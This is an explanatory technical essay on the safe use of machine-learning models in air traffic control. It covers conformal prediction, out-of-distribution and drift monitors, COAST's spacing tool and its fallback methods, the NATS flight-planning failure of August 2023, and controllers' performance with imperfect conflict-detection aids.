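Developers can calculate a separate q for each group of flights, but the formula gives a finite interval only if the number of flights in the group, n, is at least (1 − α)/α. This is 9 flights for 90% coverage and 99 for 99%. If an An-124 lands at an airport twice a year, collecting enough landings would take about 5 years for 90% coverage and 50 years for 99%. Even then, the guarantee would apply to An-124 landings on average, not specifically to those with an engine failure.

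Under distribution shift, the flights are no longer exchangeable, so the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the intervals cover 92% of arrivals that fly straight in and 5% of those that have to hold. When 2% of arrivals hold, overall coverage is 90%. In a month when 15% hold, it falls to 79%, although coverage for each kind of flight has not changed. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) notes that researchers have developed variants that remain valid under some shifts. These variants generally work only for shifts up to a certain size, which someone has to choose beforehand.

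An adaptive method changes the miss rate during operation. After each outcome, it sets

α_new = α_old + γ · (α − miss)

where miss is 1 if the outcome was outside the interval and 0 if it was inside, and γ is a small step. With a target of 10%, one miss lowers α_old, and so widens the next interval, by as much as nine hits raise it. Over a long period this brings coverage back towards 90%. But the method widens the intervals only after misses, so it is late for the first flights affected by a sudden closure.

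Simons (2026), in *Probabilistic Forecasting of Inbound Demand Using Conformal Prediction*, applied this method to forecasts of how many flights will arrive, using about two years of operational data from LVNL, the Dutch air traffic control organisation. The adaptive intervals stayed closer to 90% coverage over time than fixed ones. On a score that adds a penalty for misses to the width of each interval, the method's intervals did 25.1% better than simple statistical error margins. At 150 minutes ahead, some alert thresholds gave fewer false warnings and fewer missed cases of excess demand than the existing forecast. This is good evidence for ordinary flow management, but average coverage over two years can be close to 90% even if the intervals miss often on the few most disrupted days.

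An interval of the form f(x) ± q has the same width for every flight, so its width cannot show that a flight is unusual. Simons used a version in which the model first predicts a lower and an upper limit for each case, and the conformal step then moves both limits by the same amount. *Prediction of airport on-time performance* (2026) describes models that can predict such limits for flight delays, using the 5th and 95th percentiles to form a 90% interval. Without a conformal step, nothing guarantees that such an interval contains 90% of outcomes.

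Coverage can also vary from moment to moment. In *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023), participants in a simulation rated their workload at 3, 12 and 21 minutes. With an accepted miss rate of 5%, the conformal prediction sets contained most of the ratings for the participant shown but were too narrow at several points.

A conflict detector needs an interval that contains the aircraft's whole path, which is harder than covering one moment. The simple approach divides the accepted miss rate among the time steps, so 95% coverage of a 20-step path requires 99.75% coverage at each step. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) reports that this approach covered 99.3% of the paths in an experiment with predicted altitudes, while a method that calibrated all the steps together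 covered 95.3% with narrower intervals. Narrower intervals help controllers because fewer pairs of aircraft appear to be in conflict.

Few arrival-time studies have checked their intervals this way. *Probabilistic prediction of estimated time of arrival* (2024) criticises earlier work for producing intervals but judging them mainly by the average error of a single predicted time, which does not measure how often the intervals contain the actual arrival time.

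### Why most alarms are false

Suppose that one case in 1,000 is non-nominal, and that a monitor catches 95% of these cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the others. Among 100,000 cases, 100 are non-nominal and 95 of them trigger an alarm. So do 999 of the 99,900 ordinary cases. Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are true. In general,

share of true alarms = p·r / ( p·r + (1 − p)·a )

where p is the share of non-nominal cases, r the share of those that the monitor catches, and a the false-alarm rate.

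At an airport with 200,000 landings a year, this means five or six false alarms a day and one true alarm every two days. Catching all the non-nominal cases instead of 95% would hardly change the proportion of alarms that are true. To make half the alarms true, developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate tenfold, to about 0.1%.

Published false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) describes a monitor for predicted pedestrian movements that uses disagreement within an ensemble. It caught 211 of 230 unusual trajectories (91.7%) and wrongly flagged 869 of 6,230 normal ones (13.9%). About one alarm in five was correct in this test, where 3.6% of trajectories were unusual. If only 0.1% were unusual, about one alarm in 150 would be correct at the same detection and false-alarm rates.

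That monitor flags a whole trajectory if any single time step exceeds the threshold, which catches more unusual behaviour but also makes false alarms more likely. If a monitor checks an arrival 60 times and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 45% of ordinary arrivals will trigger at least one. The real figure would be lower because successive checks of the same flight are not independent, but developers should still state false-alarm rates per flight or per hour rather than per check.

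Requiring two monitors to agree reduces false alarms. If each had the rates in the first example and their errors were independent, together they would catch 90% of the non-nominal cases, and 90% of their joint alarms would be true. In practice, their false alarms often coincide, because both may flag an unusual aircraft, such as an An-124, on a routine approach.

### Judging a monitor by the errors it catches

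The alarm calculation counts an alarm for a routine An-124 flight as false. But the alarm was useful if the model's prediction for that flight was badly wrong.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers have been judging monitors by the wrong standard. The usual test measures how well a monitor separates inputs that resemble the training data from those that don't. But a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and the service then loses a good prediction for no reason. It may also get a familiar input wrong, and a monitor that accepts everything familiar will let the error through. Guérin and colleagues therefore define the model's scope, the set of inputs on which it is correct:

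D_f = { x : f(x) = the true answer }

A perfect monitor accepts the inputs in D_f and rejects all others. The boundary between accepted and rejected inputs depends on the model, so two models trained on the same data need different monitors.

They also object that nobody can say exactly where "unfamiliar" begins. When they brightened a set of test images in steps, a model's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The wrong answers can easily be counted at each step, but it is hard to say when the images stopped being familiar.

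To test the argument, they simulated a detector that perfectly separated familiar from unfamiliar images, using 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two networks for each. Even when the unfamiliar images showed kinds of objects absent from the training data, the detector missed more than 7% of the model's errors in most cases. It missed a larger share when the images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. The ranking of six real monitors also changed when the team counted model errors instead of unfamiliar images.

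All of these were small everyday pictures, but the argument does not depend on images. For an arrival model, developers would first have to define an error, such as a prediction more than 60 seconds out. They could then compare each prediction with the actual landing time and count how many of the errors the monitor had flagged.

This standard is difficult to apply for two reasons. Errors in rare situations are scarce in the records, so developers cannot measure precisely how many a monitor catches. For a conflict detector, the correct answer is also often unknown because a controller intervened. A check for unfamiliar inputs works without knowing the correct answer, which makes it a useful precaution even if it is a poor measure of safety. Guérin and colleagues themselves want to keep unfamiliar inputs in the test data.

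Dario and colleagues, three of whom worked on the earlier paper, combined the approaches. Their design starts with a range check, then checks the image for unusual brightness, saturation, complexity or number of edges. If the image passes both, the model looks for the runway, and a third check compares numbers inside the model with those from its correct answers in training. They tested the design on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The model made an error on 20.2% of the images.

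The last column below, calculated from the published results, shows how many errors the service would catch by rejecting the same number of images at random.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Images rejected that contained an error | The same, with random rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | 20.5% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Numbers inside the model | 10.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
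| All three | 40.8% | 9.7% | 8.2% |

The three monitors together caught about half the errors but wrongly rejected 31% of all images. The range check and the image check did little better than chance. Only the monitor inside the model was clearly more accurate, which supports Guérin and colleagues.

The result was different when the team degraded the images. Under heavy noise, the model was wrong on 82% of them. The image check rejected every image, while the monitor inside the model caught only about 6% of the errors. Under mild noise, the image check still rejected nearly every image, including the 68% that the model would have handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other but reject too many good predictions for safety-critical use. A spacing tool that withdrew its marker this often would be little help to an approach controller.

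The right response to an alarm also depends on its cause. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs outside the ODD, inputs inside it that the training data barely cover, and inputs that the data cover but the model failed to learn. Developers can respond to the second kind by collecting more data, but the third may require a different model or training method. Hodge and colleagues want each system to have an update strategy, written before deployment, that sets out what to do immediately after an alarm, how to assess its impact and how to correct the cause.

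None of these monitors is likely to detect a problem when a crew smells smoke but continues on its planned route, because the input and output both look routine.

### Measuring drift

Because drift is gradual, engineers can look for it in groups of flights instead of single ones, so even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1% of arrivals, or about 38 a week at the airport above, with a standard deviation of about six. A week with 60 alarms is strong evidence of a change, even if nobody can tell which of the 60 matter. Guérin and colleagues suggest using the rate of unfamiliar inputs to detect a fall in performance. However, storms produce alarms in clusters, so a high count in one week may be due to weather rather than drift.

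Engineers can also compare the distribution of each input with its distribution in the training data. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, used earlier to check whether data are representative, can measure the difference, but it needs separate thresholds here. If an airline's new aircraft type grows from 10% of arrivals to 30%, the divergence is 0.12, which would still count as good under the guidelines for representative data, even though a change of that size could matter a great deal for an arrival model.

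The most direct measure is the model's error, which is available for arrival times as soon as the aircraft lands. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up small excesses that would be invisible in any one flight:

C_t = max( 0, C_(t−1) + e_t − e₀ − k )

Here e_t is the error for flight t, e₀ is the normal average error, and k is an allowance for unimportant changes. The monitor raises an alarm when C_t exceeds a threshold h. With e₀ = 30 seconds, k = 5 and h = 500, a rise in the average error to 45 seconds adds about 10 to C_t per flight and triggers an alarm after about 50 flights. A rise to 36 seconds triggers one after about 500 flights. With a lower threshold, the monitor would detect both rises sooner but raise more false alarms.

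A model's prediction error may not have a single normal average. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, found that the errors of models predicting road traffic fall into distinct low and high groups, depending on the driving situation. Their version of CUSUM identifies which group applies and adjusts its threshold. On large sets of road data, this method detected changes sooner and with fewer false alarms. An arrival model might need separate error averages for clear days and days with holding.

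Average error is a poor guide to drift in rare cases. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 10,000 arrivals with 20 go-arounds, the error on the go-arounds grows from ten minutes to fifteen. The average over all flights rises by only 0.6 seconds, which is less than the allowance k, so the CUSUM would probably never detect the change. Engineers need to record errors separately for each important group, and for the rarest groups they may wait years for enough flights.

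### Retraining and the loss of rare cases

A service can retrain a model on a fixed schedule, after a known change or after an alarm. It can plan for known changes such as new arrival routes because authorities publish them in advance. It should set the conditions for an alarm beforehand, for example an average error more than 20% above normal for two weeks, or interval coverage below 85% for a month. Before retraining after an alarm, engineers should rule out a faulty sensor, since training on its data would build the sensor's errors into the model's predictions.

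A retrained model may have a lower average error and still perform worse in rare situations. One cause is that recent data may no longer include the last ice storm. Another is forgetting, which can occur when developers continue training the existing model on new flights instead of starting again, as they often do to save time. Each training step changes parameters that the model uses for both ordinary and unusual flights. If the new data contain no go-arounds, the loss does not increase when go-around predictions get worse, so nothing in the training prevents it.

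Training also involves chance, because it usually begins from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order. Two models trained on the same data may have almost the same average error but give different outputs for inputs with few similar training examples. This is also why the members of an ensemble disagree on such inputs.

Developers can keep a fixed test set of rare cases and run every new version on it. Suppose the set has 50 cases, of which the old model handles 45 correctly and the new one 40. The new model fails in seven cases that the old one handled correctly, and handles two that the old one got wrong. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the test does not prove that the new model is worse. With so few cases, a controller or safety specialist should look at each of the seven new failures instead of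 relying on the totals.

When developers replace a model, they also have to update its monitors. A monitor that uses the old model's internal values is not valid for the new one, and the conformal margin q is calculated from the old model's errors. Developers therefore have to recalibrate both on flights that the new model has not seen. They also have to repeat the test on rare cases with the monitors running, because a new model that makes two more errors than the old one may still be safer if its monitor catches them.

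## Falling back to a more conservative method

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the service has another way of doing the task. For a learned model, the alternative is often a simpler, more cautious calculation, and engineers can decide before deployment which cases should use it. In *A Framework to Use Machine Learning and Provide Assurance*, De Petris, De Visscher and colleagues describe such a design and apply it to three aircraft-spacing tools. They have tested it most fully in COAST, EUROCONTROL's method for training the models behind an arrival-spacing tool.

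### Time-based separation

The traditional wake separation is a fixed distance, which takes longer to fly when a headwind slows the aircraft over the ground. For example, a following aircraft with an airspeed of 150 knots and a minimum separation of 5 nautical miles covers that distance in 120 seconds in calm air. (The numbers in this and the following worked examples are invented.) In a 30-knot headwind it needs 150 seconds, and the runway handles 24 landings an hour instead of 30. Time-based separation keeps the 120 seconds and shortens the distance to 4 miles in that headwind.

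According to International Airport Review's *Air traffic control*, introducing this method at London Heathrow in 2015 cut delays from strong winds by 62% and recovered an average of 44 take-offs and landings a day.

Controllers cannot convert seconds into miles for every pair as the wind changes, so a tool does it and shows up to two markers on the radar screen. The final target distance is the gap the pair needs when the leader reaches the runway threshold. The initial target distance is larger, because the leader slows down first and the follower catches up. If the leader flies at 135 knots and the follower at 160 for one minute, the gap shrinks by about 0.4 miles.

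### From a prediction to a buffer

COAST uses a separate model for each of several distances from the runway threshold, such as 2 km, to predict how long an aircraft will take to reach the threshold. Each model is an elastic net, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Its predictions are close to an average, so many aircraft will fly faster than predicted, and a second model adds a buffer to allow for this.

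Let y be the distance that a pair turns out to need, f(x) the predicted distance and b(x) the buffer. The tool errs in the unsafe direction when

f(x) + b(x) < y

If the provider permits this in 2% of cases, b(x) should be the 0.98 quantile of the shortfall r = y − f(x). This is the value that r does not exceed in 98% of cases with inputs like x. A standard loss function for learning such a quantile is

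L = 0.98 · (r − b) if r > b, and 0.02 · (b − r) otherwise

The loss for a buffer that is 0.1 miles too small is then 49 times the loss for one that is 0.1 miles too large. The average loss is lowest when 2% of the shortfalls exceed the buffer.

The buffer has to vary with the conditions. Suppose the shortfall follows a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 miles for the nine pairs in ten that fly in steady wind and 0.3 miles for the rest, which fly in gusty wind. A single buffer of 0.28 miles gives an overall error rate of 2%, but the rate is 0.3% in steady wind and about 18% in gusty wind. A rate of 2% in each group would require buffers of 0.21 miles in steady wind and 0.62 miles in gusty wind. De Petris and colleagues make an even error rate across groups part of their definition of a safety-critical application, which helps against the averaging problem described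 earlier.

The service provider sets the permitted error rate and agrees it with the regulator. The provider can start from how often controllers deliver too small a gap today. Controllers usually leave some margin beyond the minimum, so a 2% error rate does not mean that 2% of landings are dangerous.

Ideally, the buffer model learns from flights that the predictive model has not seen. De Petris and colleagues recommend four separate datasets: one for the predictive models, one for the buffers, one for the coverage functions and conservative method, and one for the final validation. COAST uses three because it trains the predictive and buffer models on the same flights. This matters if the predictive model fits those flights too closely. If its errors on them are 20% smaller than on new flights, a buffer meant to give a 2% error rate will give about 5%. The next step should detect this,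 but it will then send more pairs to the fallback.

### Coverage functions

Nothing in the training guarantees that the buffer is large enough for every runway or aircraft type. Developers therefore measure the error rate for each group of flights on new data, and a coverage function records the result:

c(g) = 1 if the error rate in group g meets the target α with enough confidence, and 0 otherwise

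COAST defines its groups by airline, aircraft type, runway, wake categories and wind band. The list of approved conditions comes from measured errors, unlike a hand-written operational design domain (ODD).

The number of flights a group needs depends on how strict the test is. With no errors, about 150 flights are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 2%. But the buffer is designed for a rate of exactly 2%, so a large group that performs as designed would usually fail that test. De Petris and colleagues avoid this by requiring the statistical bounds to be "close enough" to the target. If developers accept an upper bound of 3%, a group with an observed rate of 2% needs roughly 850 flights. Choosing the tolerance is therefore a safety decision, and the regulator should see both the tolerance and the target.

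### Two aircraft pairs in the selector

The selector is a short decision tree that combines these results. A flight passes if its airline and aircraft type both pass. A pair passes if both flights, the runway, and the combination of the leader's wake category, the follower's wake category and the wind band all pass.

For pairs that fail, COAST uses a simpler calculation with two levels. If the records contain enough flights by an aircraft type, it uses the type's average airspeed in that band of surface headwind and the expected wind along the approach. If the type is too rare to average, it uses the worst-case behaviour of the whole wake category. In both cases, it adds a high quantile of the buffers found in training for that leader type, follower category and headwind band. The first level is conservative only because of this larger buffer, since it uses an average speed.

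The table shows two pairs of aircraft that each need 100 seconds of separation in a 20-knot headwind. The A320 has a typical airspeed of 140 knots. The An-124 lands at this airport twice a year, and the fastest aircraft in its wake category flies the approach at 160 knots.

| Step | Boeing 777, then Airbus A320 | Boeing 777, then An-124 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's airline and type | Pass | Pass |
| Follower's airline and type | Pass | Fail |
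| Runway | Pass | Pass |
| Wake categories and wind band | Pass | Pass |
| Method | Learned models | Worst case for the wake category |
| Distance flown in 100 seconds | 3.3 miles | 3.9 miles |
| Buffer | 0.2 miles | 0.5 miles |
| Final target distance | 3.5 miles | 4.4 miles |

If the An-124 actually flies at 145 knots, it needs only 3.5 miles. The extra 0.9 miles uses up about 26 seconds of runway time, which hardly matters because it happens only twice a year.

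De Petris and colleagues write that this approach preserves safety. That depends on the rare type behaving no worse than the recorded types in its category. Wake categories group aircraft mainly by weight and wake, so types in the same category can have very different approach speeds. An unrecorded type that flies at 170 knots would cover 4.2 miles in the 100 seconds and use up more than half the buffer.

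They also expect the downside of the fallback to stay small because few pairs fail. However, a pair passes only if both flights pass. If 10% of flights fail independently, about 19% of pairs go to the fallback.

### Validation at two levels

At the first, local level of validation, developers run the complete chain on recorded traffic not used in training and check the two target distances instead of each model separately. They look at error rates overall and by pair type and wind, because a rare group can fail consistently even when the overall error rate is low.

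The second level uses artificial inputs, including aircraft, runways and winds that the airport's records may lack. These inputs have no recorded outcomes, so developers compare COAST with a simple formula that uses only aircraft type and wind and that they calibrated on other data. COAST should give smaller buffers than the formula for common pairs and larger ones for rare pairs. The comparison can expose an absurd result, but agreement does not prove that either COAST or the formula is right.

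Developers also change the training data slightly and check that the results stay much the same. They repeat this for edge cases, feasible corner cases and values that never occurred in the records. A marker that moves by half a mile because a few flights are missing from the training data would not be reliable.

### The departure tool and the wake tool

The departure tool shows tower controllers a countdown to when they can clear the next aircraft for take-off. Four models predict the duration and length of the take-off roll, the time to reach each altitude and the airspeed during the climb. A single buffer covers the models' combined errors and variation in the wind. The coverage functions and fallback work as in COAST, but De Petris and colleagues report only a local test.

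The third tool reduces wake separation when conditions allow. *Dynamic Pairwise Wake Vortex Separations for Arrivals Using Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Frigerio, De Visscher and colleagues, 2022) uses laser measurements of the wakes of about 24,000 flights at Paris Charles de Gaulle. One model predicts when the wake will drift clear of the following aircraft's path, and another predicts when it will be weak enough to be acceptable. The tool takes the shorter of the two times, because either condition is enough.

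The drift model's permitted error rate is 3%, which is how often a wake would still have been in the follower's path at the standard distances, averaged over all winds. After training on flights from 2016, the tool was tested on flights from 2017 and shortened the separation for more than half of them, by 9 seconds on average. The average reduction ranged from 3 seconds in mild crosswinds to 37 seconds in strong ones. The drift model's error rate stayed below 3% in every crosswind band.

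The tool returns to the standard distance in several cases:

- the predicted time is longer than the standard one;
- a "support model" predicts that the wake will not drift far enough;
- the follower's type has fewer than ten recorded approaches in calm wind.

De Petris and colleagues describe the support model as checking whether there is enough training data from similar winds, but Frigerio and colleagues, who give more detail, say it estimates the probability that the wake will drift the required distance. That estimate could be high even in a wind unlike any in the 2016 data.

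Taking the shorter of two predictions also tends to select one that is wrongly short. Frigerio and colleagues checked the drift and decay models separately, so their results don't show how often the combined tool errs.

| | COAST | Departure tool | Wake tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Distance between arrivals | Time of the next take-off clearance | Reduced wake separation |
| Checks before using the learned models | Error rates by airline, type, runway, wake categories and wind | Error rates by chosen features | Support model and minimum number of approaches |
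| Fallback | Type average or category worst case, with a large buffer | The same | Standard distance |
| Validation | Recorded and artificial traffic | Recorded traffic | Recorded traffic |

The wake tool has the simplest fallback because it reverts to the standard distance, which controllers already use, so nobody has to show that a new calculation is cautious enough. However, the airport loses the tool's whole benefit for that pair of aircraft, whereas COAST's fallback keeps the benefit of time-based separation.

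### Combinations that pass every check

COAST checks most features separately, as if they affected the error independently. De Petris and colleagues call this a strong assumption that is usually unrealistic. In their example, an airline has many aircraft of type A, with a very low error rate, and a few of type B, with a very high one. The airline as a whole may fail the check because of type B, and its type A flights are then sent to the fallback method unnecessarily.

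The same assumption can also cause an unsafe result. Consider a holiday airline that flies one aircraft type to the airport only in summer, when winds are light. One day in January, an aircraft of this type arrives in a 35-knot headwind behind a common leader. It passes every check:

- the airline, because its other aircraft land all year;
- the type, because of 900 summer landings;
- the runway, because of the airport's other traffic;
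- the wake categories and wind band, because other types in the same category often land in strong wind.

The records contain no landing by this type in such a wind, but the selector uses the learned models and their smaller buffer.

Poor performance can remain hidden even where there are data. Suppose an aircraft type has 1,000 landings, and the tool's error rate is 1% for 980 of them and 50% for the 20 in strong wind. The overall rate for the type is then 2.0%. Those 20 landings are also among 2,000 strong-wind pairs in the same wake categories. If the error rate for the other 1,980 pairs is 1.4%, the rate for all 2,000 is 1.9%. Both the aircraft type and the strong-wind group can pass, although the tool is wrong for half of the landings that belong to both.

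Checking combinations of features would solve this, but each combination needs its own data. With 50 airlines, 40 types, 4 runways and 5 wind bands, there are 40,000 combinations, so 200,000 landings a year would average only five per combination. Developers could instead check only the combinations that experts expect to matter, such as type and wind, and require a minimum number of similar past cases for everything else. The system would then use the fallback for the summer aircraft.

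The framework also does not include live monitoring. The coverage functions describe the period when the data was collected, and they do not change if an airline later changes its approach speeds. A service would need to add the drift checks described earlier.

The selector also has the same gap as the ODD in the earlier example, because an aircraft that has just lost an engine can pass every check. It therefore safeguards rare pairs but offers little protection in a non-nominal situation unless someone adds a rule for that situation.

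### Use since the framework appeared

Cappellazzo reports in *Runway Throughput Enhancement Solutions* that Heathrow, Gatwick and Amsterdam used time-based separation by 2025, and that at least nine other places, including Paris Charles de Gaulle, Vienna and Zurich, planned it or had shown interest. Since December 2024, Heathrow has combined it with wake separation minima for individual pairs of aircraft types. The European scheme for such minima covers 103 types, which gives 10,609 possible pairs.

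EUROCONTROL's *AI for the European Aviation Network* describes COAST as a service that builds models for an airport from that airport's weather and flight records, and says that having to retrain at each airport remains a constraint. Retraining also matters for safety, because the coverage functions from one airport provide no information about the traffic at another.

There seems to be no public confirmation that any airport uses COAST models in daily operation. Heathrow, Amsterdam and Toronto use a tool called Intelligent Approach. According to SESAR JU, the partnership that runs the SESAR programme, it builds on SESAR research into runway delivery, but that does not show that it contains learned models. De Petris and colleagues estimate that COAST with a spacing tool can raise runway throughput at major airports by up to 5% in light wind and by more in strong wind. This is the developers'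 own figure, and there are no published error rates from live use.

### The British flight-planning failure of August 2023

The best-documented recent failure of a backup in air traffic services happened in conventional software. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, the system that prepares flight plans for British controllers stopped working. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) estimates that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

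At 08:32 the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. EUROCONTROL's software had already added extra waypoints to it. The British system extracts the part of a route that lies in UK airspace, and it proceeded as follows:

1. It identified the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point. The first two candidates were among the added waypoints and did not appear in the airline's original plan, so it rejected them.
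3. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code.
4. The system accepted DVL and so had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it. It stopped, as designed, to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers.

The backup took over, received the same plan and stopped for the same reason. Both systems had stopped about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. They had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but ran the same software on the same kind of hardware.

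NATS found in its own investigation that the failure required six conditions at once, and that the system had processed over 15 million plans since 2018 without all six occurring together. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a failure rate of one in 5 million, or one failure every 20 months at about 3 million plans a year. However, the supplier rewrote the software in 2021, and only the plans processed after the rewrite are evidence about the version that failed. The rewrite left out a check from the 2018 version that, according to tests in June 2024, would have sent this plan to staff for manual processing. Rewriting software can thus remove its handling of a rare case, just as retraining a model can.

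NATS argues correctly that nobody can test every combination in such a complex system, but its design document described how to handle duplicate waypoints, and the supplier missed that part when writing the code. The review panel therefore recommended that NATS examine how it checks software. It also concluded that the system should have been able to set the faulty plan aside. NATS replied that the software could not determine whether one plan or many had the fault. A design that set aside the first such plan and stopped after several in a row would have answered much of that objection.

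The last fallback was to enter flight plans manually and limit traffic. No safety incidents resulted, which the panel called a significant achievement, but keeping the service safe meant disrupting people's travel.

### What a safe fallback requires

The main method and its fallback should not fail for the same reason. A power cut to one of the two British systems would not have stopped the other, but a software error could stop both. Two copies of a neural network would also give the same wrong answer to the same input. NATS uses different software for the main and backup versions of its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but considered this too expensive for flight plans.

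The learned and conservative methods in COAST use the same wind data and record of the aircraft type, although they are separate calculations and De Petris and colleagues describe them as completely independent. If a faulty sensor reports a 40-knot headwind when the true figure is 10, an aircraft with an airspeed of 140 knots covers 3.6 miles in 100 seconds instead of the expected 2.8. A buffer of 0.5 miles would not make up the difference in either method. A fixed distance needs no wind data, so a spacing tool should have it as a further fallback. Under the ATM Master Plan, which sets goals for modernising European air traffic management, arrival systems should be able to switch between time-based and distance-based wake separation.

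A fallback must also be available in time and have enough capacity. The British system normally handled about 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff at seven terminals could enter about 60. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which went out of date as flights changed. At 11:00 NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour, and by 13:00 it had reduced the limit to 30. Engineers first contacted the supplier more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier found a solution in about 30 minutes.

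More staff would have kept more flights moving. NATS estimated that handling 80% of normal capacity by manual entry would require about 200 extra people and cost £10.75 million a year. The extra staff would be worth the cost only if such a failure happened more often than once every seven to nine years. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's panel accepted that the expense was not justified, partly because manual entry at that scale would also introduce errors.

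A spacing tool has a few minutes to fall back to a larger distance. Suppose the required distance rises from 3.5 to 4.4 miles when the follower is already 3.5 miles behind. Flying 20 knots slower than the leader, the follower needs 2.7 minutes to open the gap, and at a ground speed of 120 knots it covers 5.4 miles in that time. If it is closer to the runway than that, it may have to go around. The tool should therefore calculate both distances continuously and choose between them early in the approach. The wake tool uses only data from at least 15 minutes before landing so that controllers know in time about any reduction in spacing, although the wind can change afterwards.

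A fault that affects every pair at once is harder to manage. If the average interval rises from 90 to 100 seconds, the landing rate falls from 40 to 36 an hour. With ten aircraft already lined up, the last one has to land 90 seconds later. Flow managers would need to reduce the number of arrivals as soon as the tool switches to the more conservative method.

Finally, the service should not switch back and forth between methods, a problem De Petris and colleagues do not discuss. If a wind band ends at 25 knots and the headwind varies between 24 and 26, the selector could move the marker repeatedly between 3.5 and 4.4 miles. Developers can prevent this by switching to the larger distance at 25 knots and returning only after the wind has stayed below 22 knots for ten minutes. They can also keep the larger distance for any pair that has already received it.

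Before returning to the main method, engineers also need to isolate whatever caused the failure. The faulty flight plan of August 2023 stayed at the front of a queue in the message distribution system. Whenever engineers restored the connection, that system resent the plan and the flight-planning system stopped again. The cycle ended when the supplier told them to move the waiting messages into a separate queue.

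## Handing the task back to controllers

A controller who loses a conflict-detection tool may have about two minutes to take over its work, whereas the British staff who took over from the flight-planning system in August 2023 had four hours of stored data to work with.

In that time, the controller has to notice that the tool is unavailable or wrong, rebuild the traffic picture (where each aircraft is going and which pairs could come too close), decide on an instruction and transmit it. If the system withdraws the tool and raises an alert, the controller notices within a second or two. If the tool stays on the screen and is wrong, nothing alerts the controller, and noticing the error can take longer than all the other steps.

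Controllers who take the task back need skill to rebuild their mental picture of the traffic. According to *Conflict Detection*, they scan the aircraft that are, or soon will be, under their control in a structured way. Where routes are fixed, they concentrate on the places where airways cross. An experienced controller knows that an aircraft at one point and an aircraft at another will meet at a third. Winds of 50 to 100 knots can make this knowledge unreliable, because a Boeing 737-300 may then fly faster over the ground than an Airbus A380. A controller who has relied for months on a tool that allows for the wind would have to start correcting for it again during a busy hour.

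### The time budget

If two aircraft are a distance d apart and get closer at speed c, they reach the separation minimum s after

t = (d − s) / c

For two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each, the closing speed c is 16 nautical miles a minute. From 40 miles apart, they reach a 5-mile separation minimum in 35/16 = 2.2 minutes, or 131 seconds. Other geometries leave more time. The same jets converging at right angles on a point equally far from both would have 3.1 minutes, and an aircraft overtaking another by 40 knots would need more than 50 minutes to close the same 35 miles.

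The table shows how a controller might spend the 131 seconds if a tool had missed the head-on pair. The times are invented, but they illustrate how little time the controller would have to spare.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the pair that the tool missed | 20 seconds |
| Rebuild the traffic picture around it | 25 seconds |
| Decide on an instruction | 15 seconds |
| Transmit it and hear the readback | 10 seconds |
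| Crew start the descent | 10 seconds |
| Aircraft descends 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute | 30 seconds |
| Total | 110 seconds |

This leaves 21 seconds. A blocked frequency or a request to repeat the instruction could use up most of that.

Delay also removes options. If one of the two aircraft turns through an angle θ when they are a distance d apart, and both keep the same speed, they will pass each other at a distance of

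d · sin(θ/2)

A 30-degree turn therefore gives 5 miles of separation only if the aircraft are still at least 19 miles apart, which is true for the first 78 seconds. An airliner in cruise needs roughly half a minute to turn that far, so the turn should begin within about 65 seconds. In the table, the crew start to act after 80 seconds. By then, the controller needs to change an aircraft's level, turn it more sharply, or turn both aircraft, which takes two calls.

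### Experiments with imperfect aids

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced, fully qualified controllers with a conflict-detection aid in two simulated free-flight experiments. In the first, the aid was reliable, and controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

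This result is more relevant than most because the participants were professionals, but it concerns a single conflict. That limitation is hard to avoid. A controller who has just seen an aid miss a conflict will watch for the next one, so each participant can be surprised only once or twice.

Later work with controllers had similar results. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007), performance on the main task fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. Missed conflicts seemed to do slightly more harm than false alarms, but the difference was marginal. Controllers also felt more confident about working without automation when theirs was imperfect than when it was reliable. A very reliable tool may therefore leave them less confident when it fails.

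Some experiments had more favorable results. In 1989, the FAA tested an aid that displayed a message in the corner of the radar screen for most conflicts, but not all. The researchers expected people with the aid to search less and so be worse at detecting the conflicts it missed, but the results did not support this. *Benefits of Imperfect Conflict Resolution Advisory Aids for Future Air Traffic Control*, a study with 24 participants, reports benefits from an aid that also proposes solutions, even when it is sometimes wrong. These findings do not all conflict, because an imperfect aid can be better overall than no aid and still make people worse at catching its mistakes.

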